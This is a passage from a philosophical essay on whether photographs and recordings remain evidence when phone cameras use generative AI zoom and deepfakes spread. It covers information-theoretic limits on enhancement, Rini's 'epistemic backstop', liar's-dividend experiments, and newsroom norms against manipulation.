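An enthusiast for AI cameras might reply that the model makes up for this by recovering detail that the camera almost captured. Information theory puts a strict limit on that. Write S for the relevant part of the scene, such as one character on the plate, X for all the data that the sensor captured, and Y for the finished picture. The mutual information between S and X measures how much, on average, someone who knows X knows about S:

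$$I(S;X) = \sum_{s,x} p(s,x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,x)}{p(s)\,p(x)}$$

It is zero if the data have no connection with the character. If two characters are equally likely and the data always settle which one is there, it is one bit. The data-processing inequality then states that

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;X)$$

as long as the processing learned nothing about this scene except through X. The inequality holds for every possible algorithm, however good its training.

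The proof is short. We can split the information that X and Y jointly carry about S in two ways:

$$I(S;X) + I(S;Y \mid X) = I(S;Y) + I(S;X \mid Y)$$

The term I(S;Y | X) is what someone who already had the sensor data could learn from the finished picture. It is zero because the software made the picture from those data, its fixed weights and perhaps some random numbers, and the weights and random numbers have no connection with this plate. The last term, I(S;X | Y), can't be negative. It measures what someone who has seen only the finished picture could still learn from the sensor data, which is the information the processing discarded.

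The condition about learning matters because software can sometimes draw on other information about the same scene. Merging a burst of frames doesn't break the rule, since all the frames belong to X. If a phone used a close-up of the same car from the owner's photo library, the picture could contain more information about the plate than the zoomed shot did, but the extra information would come from the close-up. The moon's craters are a similar exception, because the model learned about those craters in training.

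A processed picture can still be more useful to a person than the data behind it. The inequality concerns what an ideal reader could get from each, and people aren't ideal readers. If a character on a plate has a brightness of 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the background has a brightness of 5, most people will see only black. Multiplying both by 20 makes the character readable, although it adds no information. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of blurred plates may detect differences that a police officer would miss. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* makes a related point about Fallis's notion of information, which depends on what the receiver can tell apart. So enhancement can help, as long as the model brings out what is in the data and doesn't replace it with what plates usually look like.

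### An 8 or a B

Suppose a character on the plate could be an 8 or a B, and the captured data are badly blurred. If the character is an 8, the blur looks more like an 8 with probability 0.6 and more like a B with probability 0.4. If it is a B, these probabilities are reversed. A blur that looks more like an 8 is therefore weak evidence for an 8, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5.

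Suppose also that the model has learned from its training data that a B is more common in this position, with a probability of 0.7. If the blur looks more like an 8, the model combines its prior with the data as follows:

$$P(8 \mid \text{blur like an 8}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.39$$

The probability of a B is 0.61 even when the blur looks more like an 8, and about 0.78 when it looks more like a B. A model that always chooses the likelier character will therefore print a B in both cases. The viewer gets a sharp B whatever is on the plate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the picture carries no information about this character.

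The printed B may still be right most of the time. Stegmann explains that this isn't enough, because two things can occur together often without one making the other more probable.

A model could instead choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that it prints an 8 in 39% of cases when the blur looks like an 8, and in 22% of cases when it looks like a B. The likelihood ratio of a printed 8 is then

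$$\frac{P(\text{prints 8} \mid 8)}{P(\text{prints 8} \mid \text{B})} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.391 + 0.4 \times 0.222}{0.4 \times 0.391 + 0.6 \times 0.222} \approx 1.12$$

The sharp picture is some evidence, but it is weaker than the blurred one even though it looks much stronger. If other evidence made the two characters equally likely, a blur that looked like an 8 would raise the probability of an 8 to 60%, while a sharp 8 from this model would raise it to about 53%. An officer who assumes that sharp characters are right 99 times in 100 would be 99% sure.

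Choosing at random gives perfectly realistic results in Blau and Michaeli's sense, because over many pictures the model produces 8s and Bs in the same proportions as real plates. But it reduces the mutual information from about 0.024 bits to about 0.0008, roughly a thirtieth. Most of that information was in the model but not in the single picture it produced. If someone ran the model a hundred times on the same data, getting about 39 sharp 8s would indicate a blur like an 8, and getting about 22 would indicate a blur like a B, so the whole set of pictures would be nearly as informative as the blur. A phone that displayed "8 or B, with the data favouring 8 by 3 to 2" would lose none of the information.

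The loss depends on how strong the model's prior is relative to the data. With equal priors for 8 and B, a model that chose the likelier character would print whichever one the blur favoured, and the ratio would stay at 1.5. With a prior of 0.7 for B, it prints an 8 only when the data favour an 8 by more than 7 to 3. In better light, the data might favour the true character by 19 to 1. The model would then print whichever character the data favoured, and the sharp character would be as good evidence as the data.

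### Why the car can survive when the plate doesn't

The car in the resident's photograph covers far more pixels than any character on its plate, and an empty kerb would have produced very different data. A model would need an extremely strong prior against parked cars to remove the car from the image. The photograph therefore remains strong evidence that a car was there, even if its likelihood ratio for an 8 on the plate is close to 1. For details such as the car's colour, the strength of the evidence will be somewhere in between.

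Ordinary photographs also preserve some features better than others. *Three Kinds of Realism About Photographs* (Benovsky 2011) describes a slow exposure in which a moving train is blurred. A faster shutter would have shown the train in more detail but lost information about its movement. With a very long exposure, a crowded street can look empty because nobody stays still long enough to register. People still treat photographs as evidence, but a sensible viewer who knows the exposure time will rely on this one for the buildings and not for the people.

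On this view, recordings can still be evidence after AI processing. The processing reduces the information they carry by different amounts for different features, and sometimes not at all. This seems better than trusting the whole picture or rejecting it because part of it is invented, and it agrees with the test of holding the model's training fixed.

Cohen and Meskin's condition about viewers is harder to satisfy. On their account, a type of picture can carry some kind of information even if individual examples occasionally fail, so photographs at extreme zoom might well count as a type that is informative about cars but not about plates. However, viewers don't sort pictures that finely. They recognise the resident's picture as a photograph and trust it equally about the car and the plate, when to satisfy the condition they would need to trust it about the car and doubt it about the plate.

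## The view that recordings are becoming testimony

Viewers who can't tell which parts of a picture to trust may have to ask someone, such as the person who took it or an engineer who knows the phone. People have long used recordings to check what others tell them. A recording is little use for that if viewers can trust it only by trusting the person who presents it.

### A photograph and someone's word

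Philosophers use "testimony" broadly to mean what we learn by taking someone's word for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) argues that a speaker's words are a reason for belief because the speaker takes responsibility for their truth, whereas a photograph doesn't need anyone to do so. A photograph taken by a timer with nobody there would be just as good a record.

Cavedon-Taylor takes this to mean that some reasons to doubt a person's word are not reasons to doubt the same person's photographs. Suppose the police learn that the resident has a grudge against the car's owner. They now have a good reason to doubt the resident's statement that the car was in the street, but little reason to doubt an ordinary photograph of it there, unless the resident could have faked it.

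Cavedon-Taylor counts handmade pictures, but not photographs, as testimony because we rely on the artist's skill and honesty when we learn from a painting. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) gives the example of Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a Greek temple in Sicily, which didn't match Rini's memory of visiting it. Rini couldn't work out why until a photograph made the reason clear at once. Klenze had painted the temple and the nearby city from an angle that doesn't exist, to get a better composition.

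### Rini's epistemic backstop

Rini argues that recordings also affect how people speak to one another. When people tell us something, we assume that they are sincere and know what they are talking about. Those who often fail on either count get a reputation as liars or fools, and fear of that reputation gives even dishonest people a reason to be careful. Recordings are a backstop to this arrangement because they can expose false statements and so discourage people from making them.

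Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. He resigned in 1974, within weeks of handing over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body, but he soon had to resign.

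Rini thinks deterrence matters even more than correction, and that it works even when no recording exists. After firing FBI director James Comey in 2017, Donald Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope that there are no 'tapes'" of their conversations. No tapes appeared, and many observers found Comey more credible because he had presumably known that tapes might exist when he gave his account. Rini limits the argument to public events, since most people don't expect anyone to record them at home. Rini doesn't measure the deterrent effect, but suspects that people lie less than they did before recording became common.

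In Rini's view, the backstop fails when people can plausibly dismiss recordings as fakes. Fallis worries that fakes reduce the information in videos, whereas Rini worries about a series of public disputes in which someone denies that a damaging recording is real and nobody can settle the matter. This could happen even if the public never believed a single fake. After enough disputes, Rini writes, recordings could become "no more authoritative than paintings", and only as reliable as the reputation of whoever made them. People would then have less reason to speak carefully, because they could call any recording that contradicted them a fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that guilty people gain from such denials.

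One objection is that people have known about altered photographs for a century without any such collapse. Stalin's retouchers removed comrades who had fallen out of favor from pictures, and Photoshop later made the same trick easy. Rini's best reply, of several, is that video has acted as a backstop for photographs. When a 2019 photograph seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger on stage, a journalist looked for a video of the event, which showed something only slightly less strange.

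Another reply is that fakes can now be made faster. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters found two videos, from different angles, showing him do it. The videos were convincing partly because it was safe to assume that nobody could fake two matching videos overnight, and that assumption is much less safe now. Rini also expects people to flood public debate with conflicting fakes, until audiences stop trying to work out which are real.

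Recordings may not be as special as this argument requires. *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* denies that they are the only backstop for testimony, and documents and other witnesses can also expose a lie. Joshua Habgood-Coote goes further, denying that recordings ever worked independently of the people who handle them. But even if Rini exaggerates their role, losing one good check on what people say could still do a lot of harm.

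### When an honest person can't vouch for a picture

Rini is mainly concerned with people who fake recordings or falsely call them fake. Generative processing during capture extends the problem to honest people. The resident can truthfully say when and where they took the photograph, and that they haven't edited it. But they never read the distant plate, so they can't vouch for its number.

Nobody else can vouch for it either. The phone's engineers could explain how the zoom treats small text, but they know nothing about this car. According to Moran, a speaker takes responsibility for a claim, which the software that produced the characters can't do.

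The philosopher Francesco Pierini, as summarised by Cavedon-Taylor, argues that when someone puts a new face into a real video, the face should be read like a drawing and the rest like a photograph. The right way to read a drawing depends on what its maker intended, while the right way to read a photograph depends on what was in front of the camera. This proposal does not quite cover the zoomed plate, whose invented characters depend on neither the scene nor anyone's intention to show a particular number. In this respect they are worse than testimony, because a witness who gives the police a plate number has at least tried to report what was there.

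This kind of processing also gives people a new way to dispute genuine recordings. Someone recorded saying they "can pay" could claim that they said "can't" and that the calling software dropped the "t" when it filled a gap in the audio. They might be right, even if nobody faked anything. But generative capture mostly helps people dispute small details, such as an exact word or digit. It wouldn't have helped Nixon, because filling an 80-millisecond gap can't add an order to the CIA. Fabrication, by contrast, makes it easier to deny that a whole conversation took place.

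### Does needing a witness turn a picture into testimony?

Magnus thinks Rini confuses two questions: whether it makes sense to believe photographs by default, and whether what they show depends on somebody's beliefs. The answers can differ. If official blueprints are nearly always accurate, for example, we may sensibly believe them by default, even though their lines depend on what the drafter believed.

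We may have to take someone's word that a picture is an unedited photograph, although we could also investigate its history ourselves. Magnus seems right that taking their word doesn't turn what the picture shows into testimony, because they have told us nothing about its content. Similarly, if a neighbour tells us that a thermometer works, we still learn the temperature from the thermometer and not from the neighbour, who may not know it.

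Cavedon-Taylor's 2013 article, in a passage that Rini quotes, reaches a similar conclusion about what would happen if people lost faith in photographs. Viewers would need positive reasons to think that each photograph had been made reliably, so their knowledge would depend on inference, like a detective's from clues, rather than on testimony.

So "testimony" is probably the wrong word for what recordings are becoming, but Rini's practical worry doesn't depend on the word. Magnus deliberately leaves aside whether trusting recordings by default is still wise. In a dispute, the person vouching for a recording is often one of the parties, and the other side needs to know how much the recording adds to that person's word.

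Suppose a reporter says that an official harassed her, and on her word alone the odds that he did are 9 to 1. A truthful reporter would have a recording 20% of the time, and a lying one would produce a convincing fake 1% of the time. The recording then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the odds to 180 to 1. If a lying reporter would produce a fake 5% of the time, the ratio falls to 4, and the odds are 36 to 1. The ratio would be 1, leaving the odds at 9 to 1, only if lying reporters had convincing recordings as often as truthful ones. The recording would then be only as good as the reporter's word, as Rini fears. We move towards that point as fakes become easier to make, but recordings can lose a lot of their value and still add something to what people say.

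Generative zoom is also a problem for Magnus's reply, which assumes that what a genuine photograph shows depends on the scene. The plate number may not depend on the scene, even in an unedited picture.

### Showing and telling

Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, argues that realistic synthetic media reduce our ability to show things to one another, as opposed to telling one another about them. The distinction comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In both cases, a communicator wants the audience to believe something and to recognise this wish. In telling, that recognition is meant to help produce the belief, whereas in showing, independent evidence is meant to produce it.

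In Grice's example, Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, and she doesn't have to take Herod's word that John is dead. But if you draw your brother with red hair to let a friend know his hair colour, you are only telling your friend, because you could have used any colour. Hyska's test is whether people think the communicator could have made the evidence up.

Photographs used to pass this test fairly well. In the 1870s Eadweard Muybridge photographed a running horse, and his patron Leland Stanford showed the pictures to the French painter Meissonier, who had studied horses for thirty years. Meissonier first suspected that someone had removed a position he had often painted, but then accepted that he had misperceived how horses move. A description would probably have persuaded him less easily.

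Hyska argues that synthetic images make this kind of showing impossible. The audience will accept that the picture is a photograph only if they trust the communicator, and they then accept it because of that trust, so the communicator is only telling them.

Hyska thinks the main loss is moral and political. Suppose a campaigner asks the owner of a small business to help defeat a corrupt local politician who could refuse the business a licence. If the campaigner only tells the owner about the corruption, the owner takes a risk on the campaigner's word and remains dependent on it. A trustworthy video would let the owner judge the evidence directly. Showing therefore keeps people who act together on more equal terms, and it expresses respect even when the audience would have believed the statement alone. Hyska doesn't claim that telling is wrong, and sees a benefit in using AI images to tell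 others vividly what future we hope for or fear.

Having to trust someone that a recording is genuine does not seem enough to turn showing into telling. Even Salome, who is shown John the Baptist's head, has to assume that it isn't a likeness. Someone who trusts a friend that a video is genuine relies on the friend for much less than someone who has only the friend's description of it. Fakes make viewers rely more on others, but presumably viewers always did so to some extent.

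Hyska's account also fits fabrication better than generative capture, because it depends on what people think the communicator could have made up. The resident who hands over the zoomed photograph counts as showing the police the plate, since everyone involved thinks the number came from the car, even though it may be wrong. Showing in this sense becomes difficult only after people learn what the phone does.

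### Could fakes defeat themselves?

Cavedon-Taylor finds a more optimistic argument in several papers in a 2024 collection in the journal *Synthese*. Fakes can deceive people only while people still believe recordings, so if fakes become common enough, people will stop taking them at face value. Marco Viola and Cristina Voto apply this argument to pornographic fakes made without consent. They expect such videos to become less harmful as viewers grow more sceptical, though they admit this could take a long time.

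Cavedon-Taylor doubts that fakes will become harmless as they become normal, for two reasons. First, a fake can make viewers associate a person with an act even if nobody believes it happened. Second, people might have made the same prediction about trolling in the early days of the internet, but trolling is still harmful even though it has become normal.

The optimistic argument is also a poor answer to Rini. It predicts that fakes will stop deceiving people because people no longer believe recordings, which is what Rini fears. That disbelief would help a guilty politician dismiss a genuine tape. The argument offers little hope for generative zoom either, because users have no reason to become more sceptical if they never notice the invented details.

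### Does crying fake work?

Researchers have tested parts of Rini's prediction. *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* describes a 2020 experiment in which Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people one of three versions of a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The video seems to have caused more doubt than false belief. About 15% of those who saw a four-second clip thought Obama had really made the insult, as did 16% of those who saw a longer clip and 17% of those who saw a version that revealed the fake. More than a third of those who saw either clip without the reveal said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal.

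Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can benefit from such doubt. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched a report of a real political scandal and then, in most cases, read an invented response from the politician. Some responses called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents. For comparison, other participants saw an apology, a simple denial or no response.

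Among the 11,820 people who read about the scandals, calling the scandals fake raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a simple denial. It worked across party lines. Calling the scandals fake was largely ineffective among the 3,467 people who saw video of them, although blaming opponents did help in one study.

We would expect this difference if video still had its evidential privilege, because a politician's word counts for more against a written report than against a recording. The results count against the view that recordings had already become no better than testimony. But Schiff and colleagues had submitted the first version of their article by April 2022, before AI video was as convincing as it is now. They also found that politicians' claims of fakery didn't consistently make people doubt the scandal. Some people may just have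 wanted a reason to keep supporting the politician.

A later experiment found a liar's dividend for video too. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) describes a study from early 2024 with 182 participants in Germany, most of them students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech, accompanied by a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

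| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After deepfake claim | After apology | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 4.4 and 4.1 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0.22 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated | 5.2 and 4.1 | 4.1 and 3.3 | 0.11 |

The table gives separate averages for the two politicians. Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of statement explains, leaving out variation explained by the other factors tested. A value of 0.22 is a large effect by the usual conventions.

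This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, so the experiment may partly measure how much confessing hurts a politician. For video, Schiff and colleagues compared claiming it was fake with saying nothing, which is a harder test. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that greater suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. Most of the advantage that politicians who called the video fake had over those who apologised seems to have had little to do with doubts about the recording.

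The responses of participants who read an apology may be more worrying for recordings in general. One of the genuine clips averaged 4.1 on the manipulation scale, where 4 meant "undecided", even though the politician had admitted it was real. Some viewers may have doubted the video before anyone encouraged them to, although the slurred speech might also have made them suspect that someone had slowed the clip down.

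Neither team found that false claims of fakery reduced trust in the media in general. In the German study, people more inclined to think the genuine video was fake trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.20), and their distrust may have come first. Trust in the media is also different from trust in recordings. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues found in 2026 that realistic AI videos disrupt viewers' confidence in authentic ones, which supports Rini's concern more directly. However, Rini predicted a gradual loss of trust over years of public disputes, and an experiment that shows people a few videos can't establish whether that is happening.

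## The view that social practice always did the work

Rini's argument assumes that recordings once let people check what others told them without trusting anybody. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that they never did. Anyone who learned something from a photograph was relying on camera makers, photographers, printers and editors to follow certain rules, and on employers and colleagues to punish people who broke them. If so, AI threatens recordings mainly by upsetting these arrangements, which people may be able to repair.

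### Trusting many people at once

Rini treats learning from a video either as something we do for ourselves, like looking round a room, or as taking the videographer's word. Habgood-Coote thinks this leaves out a common case, in which we rely on a group without relying on any particular member. In an example from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, someone who thinks "if that had happened, I would have heard about it by now" is relying on newspapers, gossip and public announcements taken together.

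Goldberg takes a similar view of instruments. We can hold the people who design, operate and maintain a thermometer responsible for a wrong reading, but not the thermometer itself. If they follow suitable rules, a reading justifies a belief about the temperature. Otherwise the belief is unjustified, even if it is true. On this view, the thermometer in Cohen and Meskin's example keeps its connection with the room only while people look after it.

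Habgood-Coote draws on Dominic Lopes, who asked why digital editing had not destroyed people's trust in photographs, even though it was easy and newsrooms and forensic laboratories had largely given up film. Lopes answered that manipulating a photograph is unprofessional in these fields, and people who do it can expect punishment.

Deceptive deepfakes break the same rules as misleading cuts, altered speeds and old videos with new captions. Habgood-Coote therefore thinks deepfakes make recordings somewhat less trustworthy without turning them into a different kind of evidence.

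### Faked photographs before computers

Manipulated photographs are almost as old as photography. William Mumler made "spirit photographs", which seemed to show ghosts, by exposing the same picture more than once. He presented them as genuine and apparently convinced much of the public. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The column raised concerns about private reputations and future historians, similar to today's concerns about deepfakes.

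Two years later, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series on the Commune's crimes. He photographed the streets where the killings had happened and actors posed for the scenes, and replaced the actors' heads with those of Commune members. He pasted the pieces together, touched up the joins with paint, and added dates and lists of the people shown. The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards. In the 1930s a historian still took them for unaltered photographs of staged events.

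Newspapers also published altered photographs. Until the 1880s, most photographs in illustrated papers were copies that artists made by hand and often embellished. When new printing methods let papers reproduce photographs directly, printers kept altering them. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'."

According to the historian Andie Tucher, whose work Habgood-Coote uses, reporters in the 1880s added invented details to give their stories colour, and "faking" was a neutral word for it. By the late 1890s journalists had begun to present themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "fake" became an insult. News photographers later did the same, emphasising the camera's mechanical objectivity and their own commitment to the truth, and calling colleagues who manipulated pictures fakers. The effort did not succeed everywhere, and in the 1920s the *New York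 Evening Graphic* was still illustrating scandals with staged and composite photographs.

Habgood-Coote argues from this history that if deepfakes made recordings useless, the earlier fakes would have done so too, and we would have to doubt knowledge from recordings in general. That doesn't quite follow, because someone could reasonably think that newspaper photographs deserved little trust in 1890 and much more in 1960. The history better supports the conclusion that a profession can earn trust after a period of widespread faking. But the profession earned that trust partly by appealing to the camera, so the history doesn't show that the camera's mechanism was unimportant.

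### What cameras have in common

Abell explains why photographs are good evidence by appealing to both the camera and the people who build and buy it. On Abell's account, pictures of a certain kind are good evidence to the extent that they are rich and are made by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce accurate pictures. A rich picture carries information about many features of its subject in a form that people can take in by looking. A colour negative, for example, carries information about the colour of a car, but a jury could see the colour more easily in a print.

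Camera images are rich in detail largely because most cameras record every part of a scene at once, whereas someone drawing has to add one detail after another while the scene changes.

Reliability comes from cameras' standardised function. Film and digital cameras work quite differently, but most will produce an accurate picture of a given scene. Abell calls this "a purely contingent fact". Designers could have built cameras that distort everything, and may have chosen not to because they assumed customers wanted accuracy.

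The standard function also lets viewers rely on a photograph without knowing much about the photographer. Someone drawing a face can give it any shape, but a photographer needs something like a distorting lens to misrepresent its shape.

Abell's comparison with court artists poses a difficulty for the view that social practice alone makes recordings good evidence. Professional norms and the threat of unemployment make court drawings more reliable than most drawings. Yet if courts allowed cameras, most newspapers would print photographs instead, because photographs are richer and more reliable still.

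Abell distinguishes two kinds of digital manipulation. Software that systematically alters shapes or colours makes photographs less accurate but keeps them dependent on the scene, so it lowers the reliability of digital photography. Retouching a picture pixel by pixel breaks that dependence, and Abell thinks the result is no longer purely photographic. Such retouching therefore doesn't count against the reliability of photography in general, although viewers who can't detect it will trust the picture too much.

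A generative zoom fits neither description well. Like retouching, it stops small details from depending on the scene, but it happens inside the camera as part of normal operation, so we can't set it aside as a later alteration. It seems to make the photographic process less reliable, at least for small text. It also adds no richness in Abell's sense, because invented lettering carries no information about the plate. Cameras also work in less standard ways now, since one phone may show a distant sign as a blur and another as sharp but meaningless lettering.

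### When a photograph begins to exist

Supporters of the new theory of photography argue that processing and human choice were always part of photography and never disqualified a picture. Abell argues that retouched pictures are not purely photographic, but these supporters reject the same conclusion about pictures reworked by software.

Dawn Wilson, who first published the theory as Dawn Phillips, argues in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing* (2022) that people have been mistaken since the 1830s about when a photograph comes into existence. They imagine the scene stamping its image on the film while the shutter is open, the way a boot leaves a copy of its shape in snow as soon as it touches the ground.

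In Wilson's account, the open shutter allows only a "photographic event", in which light changes a sensitive surface for a limited time. This leaves a register of the light, which consists of microscopic specks of metal on film or a file made from electrical charges in a digital camera. A photograph exists only after chemicals or software turn the register into a visible image, a step Wilson calls rendering.

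Costello (2017), in *What's So New About the “New” Theory of Photography?*, points out that different software could turn the same digital data into sound. Costello also raises an odd consequence of the theory for the 2,500 rolls of film that the photographer Garry Winogrand left undeveloped when he died. Under the theory, none of the photographs that others later made from them existed in his lifetime.

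Costello discusses Lopes's definition of a photograph as an image made by a process that includes a photographic event and further steps for producing images. The definition hardly limits those steps. Darkroom printers could hold back light from one part of a print, give more to another, or combine several negatives, and the results were still photographs.

Wilson adds that a photograph is a record of the scene only if both registration and rendering are "witless", the philosopher John Kulvicki's term for processes that run without anyone's judgement about what the picture shows. A darkroom assistant who follows a fixed recipe while ignoring the image is rendering it witlessly. The photographer Vincent Duault used his judgement about the image when he painted developing fluid onto parts of a self-portrait with his fingers, so Wilson counts the result as a photograph but not as a record.

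### One more kind of development?

The resident's zoomed picture of the car easily meets Lopes's definition, because light reached a sensor and software turned the data into an image. In that sense, generative processing is one more kind of development, so it doesn't help to object that the picture isn't a real photograph. Wilson (2024), in *Covers, Concreteness, and Craft*, excludes screenshots of video games because no sensor registered light from a scene, and a picture generated from a written prompt fails for the same reason. The new theory therefore neatly separates fabricated pictures from partly generated ones. Habgood-Coote's terminology doesn't make this distinction, because it counts even a photograph from a camera with learned autofocus as a "deepfake", although autofocus only changes where the lens focuses and doesn't draw any of the picture.

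It is harder to decide whether the zoomed picture is a record. The process looks witless because nobody judged which characters the plate should show. But Wilson also requires a recording to allow playback, meaning that the process can reproduce the pattern of light the camera received. When software turns "GQB" into "608", the picture does not show that pattern, even though nobody intervened. A faulty darkroom machine could also spoil the pattern, but it would usually leave a stain or a blur rather than different characters.

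It is also doubtful whether such software is witless in Kulvicki's sense, which, as Wilson explains it, requires the whole system to be indifferent to what it records. Samsung's camera software enhances the moon after recognising it, and Google's switches off generative zoom when it detects a person. Both treat a scene differently depending on how they classify it, even though no person makes the decision. Generative processing therefore seems to be a real break with earlier kinds of development, but only for the details that the model supplies.

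Wilson's later paper also suggests a way to limit the damage. A photographer can develop exposed film only once, but software can render a digital register many times. If the camera keeps the sensor data, someone can make another picture without the generative step and compare the two. The second file that recent Pixel Pro phones save serves much the same purpose.

Costello thinks supporters of the new theory still have to explain why people trust photographs. Suppose someone processes a photograph of the Eiffel Tower until it looks like the Taj Mahal. Lopes's definition doesn't clearly prevent the result from counting as a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but nobody should use it to find out what the tower looks like.

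Lopes answers that fields concerned with knowledge add their own rules. Codes of practice forbid press photographers to manipulate images and require crime-scene photographers to establish scale and colour accurately. In a laboratory, manipulation can even make a picture more informative. Astronomers may give different gases arbitrary colours to make them easier to tell apart, and this does no harm because they know what each colour stands for. Viewers have no similar way to interpret the characters that AI invents on a number plate.

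Supporters of the older view can accept much of this. Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, suggests that the causal theory, which holds that a photograph gets its content from the world, might still describe documentary photography even if it doesn't fit every artistic use. The two sides may then be closer than they appear, since both can accept that a news photograph should depend on the scene. They disagree about how much the camera ensures this and how much the newsroom does.

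### Rules against altering the picture

In 1989, as digital editing tools were just reaching professional photographers, the Associated Press adopted a policy that the content of a photograph "will never be changed or manipulated in any way". Newspapers could be strict about such rules. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* fired Brian Walski for combining two pictures, taken moments apart, of a British soldier directing civilians near Basra in Iraq. The soldier and the civilians had all been there, but the combined picture showed them in an arrangement that never occurred.

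Costello argues that if newsrooms need such codes, nothing in photography itself can prevent manipulation. That seems right, but the 1989 policy also depends on how cameras work. Its rule that people leave the camera's picture alone helps readers only if that picture already depends on the scene.

Generative capture undermines this division of labour. A photographer who uses a Pixel's generative zoom and changes nothing afterwards has followed the 1989 policy, but may still submit a photograph containing lettering that the phone invented. In August 2023 the agency published guidance forbidding staff to use generative AI to add or remove elements of photographs, video or sound. Read strictly, this rules out generative zoom as well as editing, but photographers can comply only if they know which features of a phone are generative. For the phones on sale in 2026, a usable rule would probably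 have to specify zoom levels and settings, and require photographers to submit the non-generative file where the phone saves one.

### Unknown tools and silent changes

A rule against generated detail can't guide people who don't know that their tools generate it. The Pixel owners who posted rebuilt pictures of the eclipse, for example, weren't trying to fool anyone. Sanctions can discourage deception, but they can't correct a model's mistakes. In the earlier made-up example, the resident was honest, but the heavily zoomed picture was still weak evidence of the plate number, and threatening the resident with prison wouldn't make it stronger.

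Goldberg's account allows a reply, because the people who design an instrument are also part of the practice, and we can hold them to its norms. In a discouraging example from Habgood-Coote's history, manufacturers until the 1980s set up film and its processing to show white skin accurately. Printers checked their colours against charts of pale-skinned women, known as "Shirleys" after the first model. Photographs misrepresented the tone of darker skin and often hid faces in shadows that weren't there. Habgood-Coote counts this as a failure of norms, even though no photographer had to lie. It lasted for decades although anyone could compare the pictures with the people in them, and a wrong character on a distant number plate is much harder to notice.

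Software updates make supervision even harder. A photographer who had tested a type of film could usually expect the next roll to behave the same way. A phone maker can use an update to change how the camera processes small text, so a test that a newsroom ran in spring may no longer apply in autumn. The newsroom could record the software version with every picture and repeat the test after each update. But it would need to know when the processing had changed, and manufacturers' descriptions are often too vague to help, as with Microsoft's "AI powered" codec.

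### Cheap fakes and institutional backstops

Habgood-Coote also underestimated how quickly faking would become easy. The examples in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* include a 2022 video of Ukraine's president in which the head sits off-centre on the neck. Making a good fake now takes less skill than it did then. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) says OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, and calls the threat of deepfakes well established.

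Easy fabrication is a particular problem for a view that relies on sanctions, because sanctions only deter people who have something to lose. Walski had a job to lose, and Appert needed actors, photographs of the right streets and considerable darkroom skill. Someone posting a fake from an anonymous account may need none of these, and may have no employer or reputation to worry about.

Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, is less worried, because people have adjusted before when forgery became easier. We accept banknotes without much thought because security features, criminal penalties and government enforcement keep counterfeits rare. Printed letterheads were harder to forge than handwriting until cheap colour printing reversed this. Cheng expects trust in video and sound to fall in the same way if convincing fakes become easy to make. People would then have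 to judge a recording by its source rather than its medium.

Cheng's argument supports institutions as a remedy, but not the view that recordings always owed their credibility to social practice. American courts traditionally treated photographs as illustrations of a witness's testimony. Cheng thinks this was backwards, because the picture usually made the witness believable. If so, the camera's mechanism contributed some of the credibility, which people are now having to replace.

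Gavin Wilde (2025), a former director on the US National Security Council, accepts in *Pyrite or Panic?* that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from genuine recordings, but he recommends better institutional backstops rather than digital ones. *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, a podcast by Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025), places deepfakes in a centuries-long history of fakery and considers responses that depend less on technology.

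One advantage of this approach is that institutions can do a lot without spotting fakes by eye. A newspaper can find out who made a recording, look for other witnesses, publish corrections and dismiss people who deceive it. It can therefore keep using recordings even if fakes become visually perfect.

Institutions can also fake images and video themselves. The American Prospect mentions the White House's altered picture of a protester in Minnesota and a deepfake that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released during the 2026 midterm campaign. The deepfake showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico "reading" his own old social media posts, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters. According to the magazine, public objections now do less to deter such behaviour. Professional codes also do little to restrain organisations that don't need the profession's approval.

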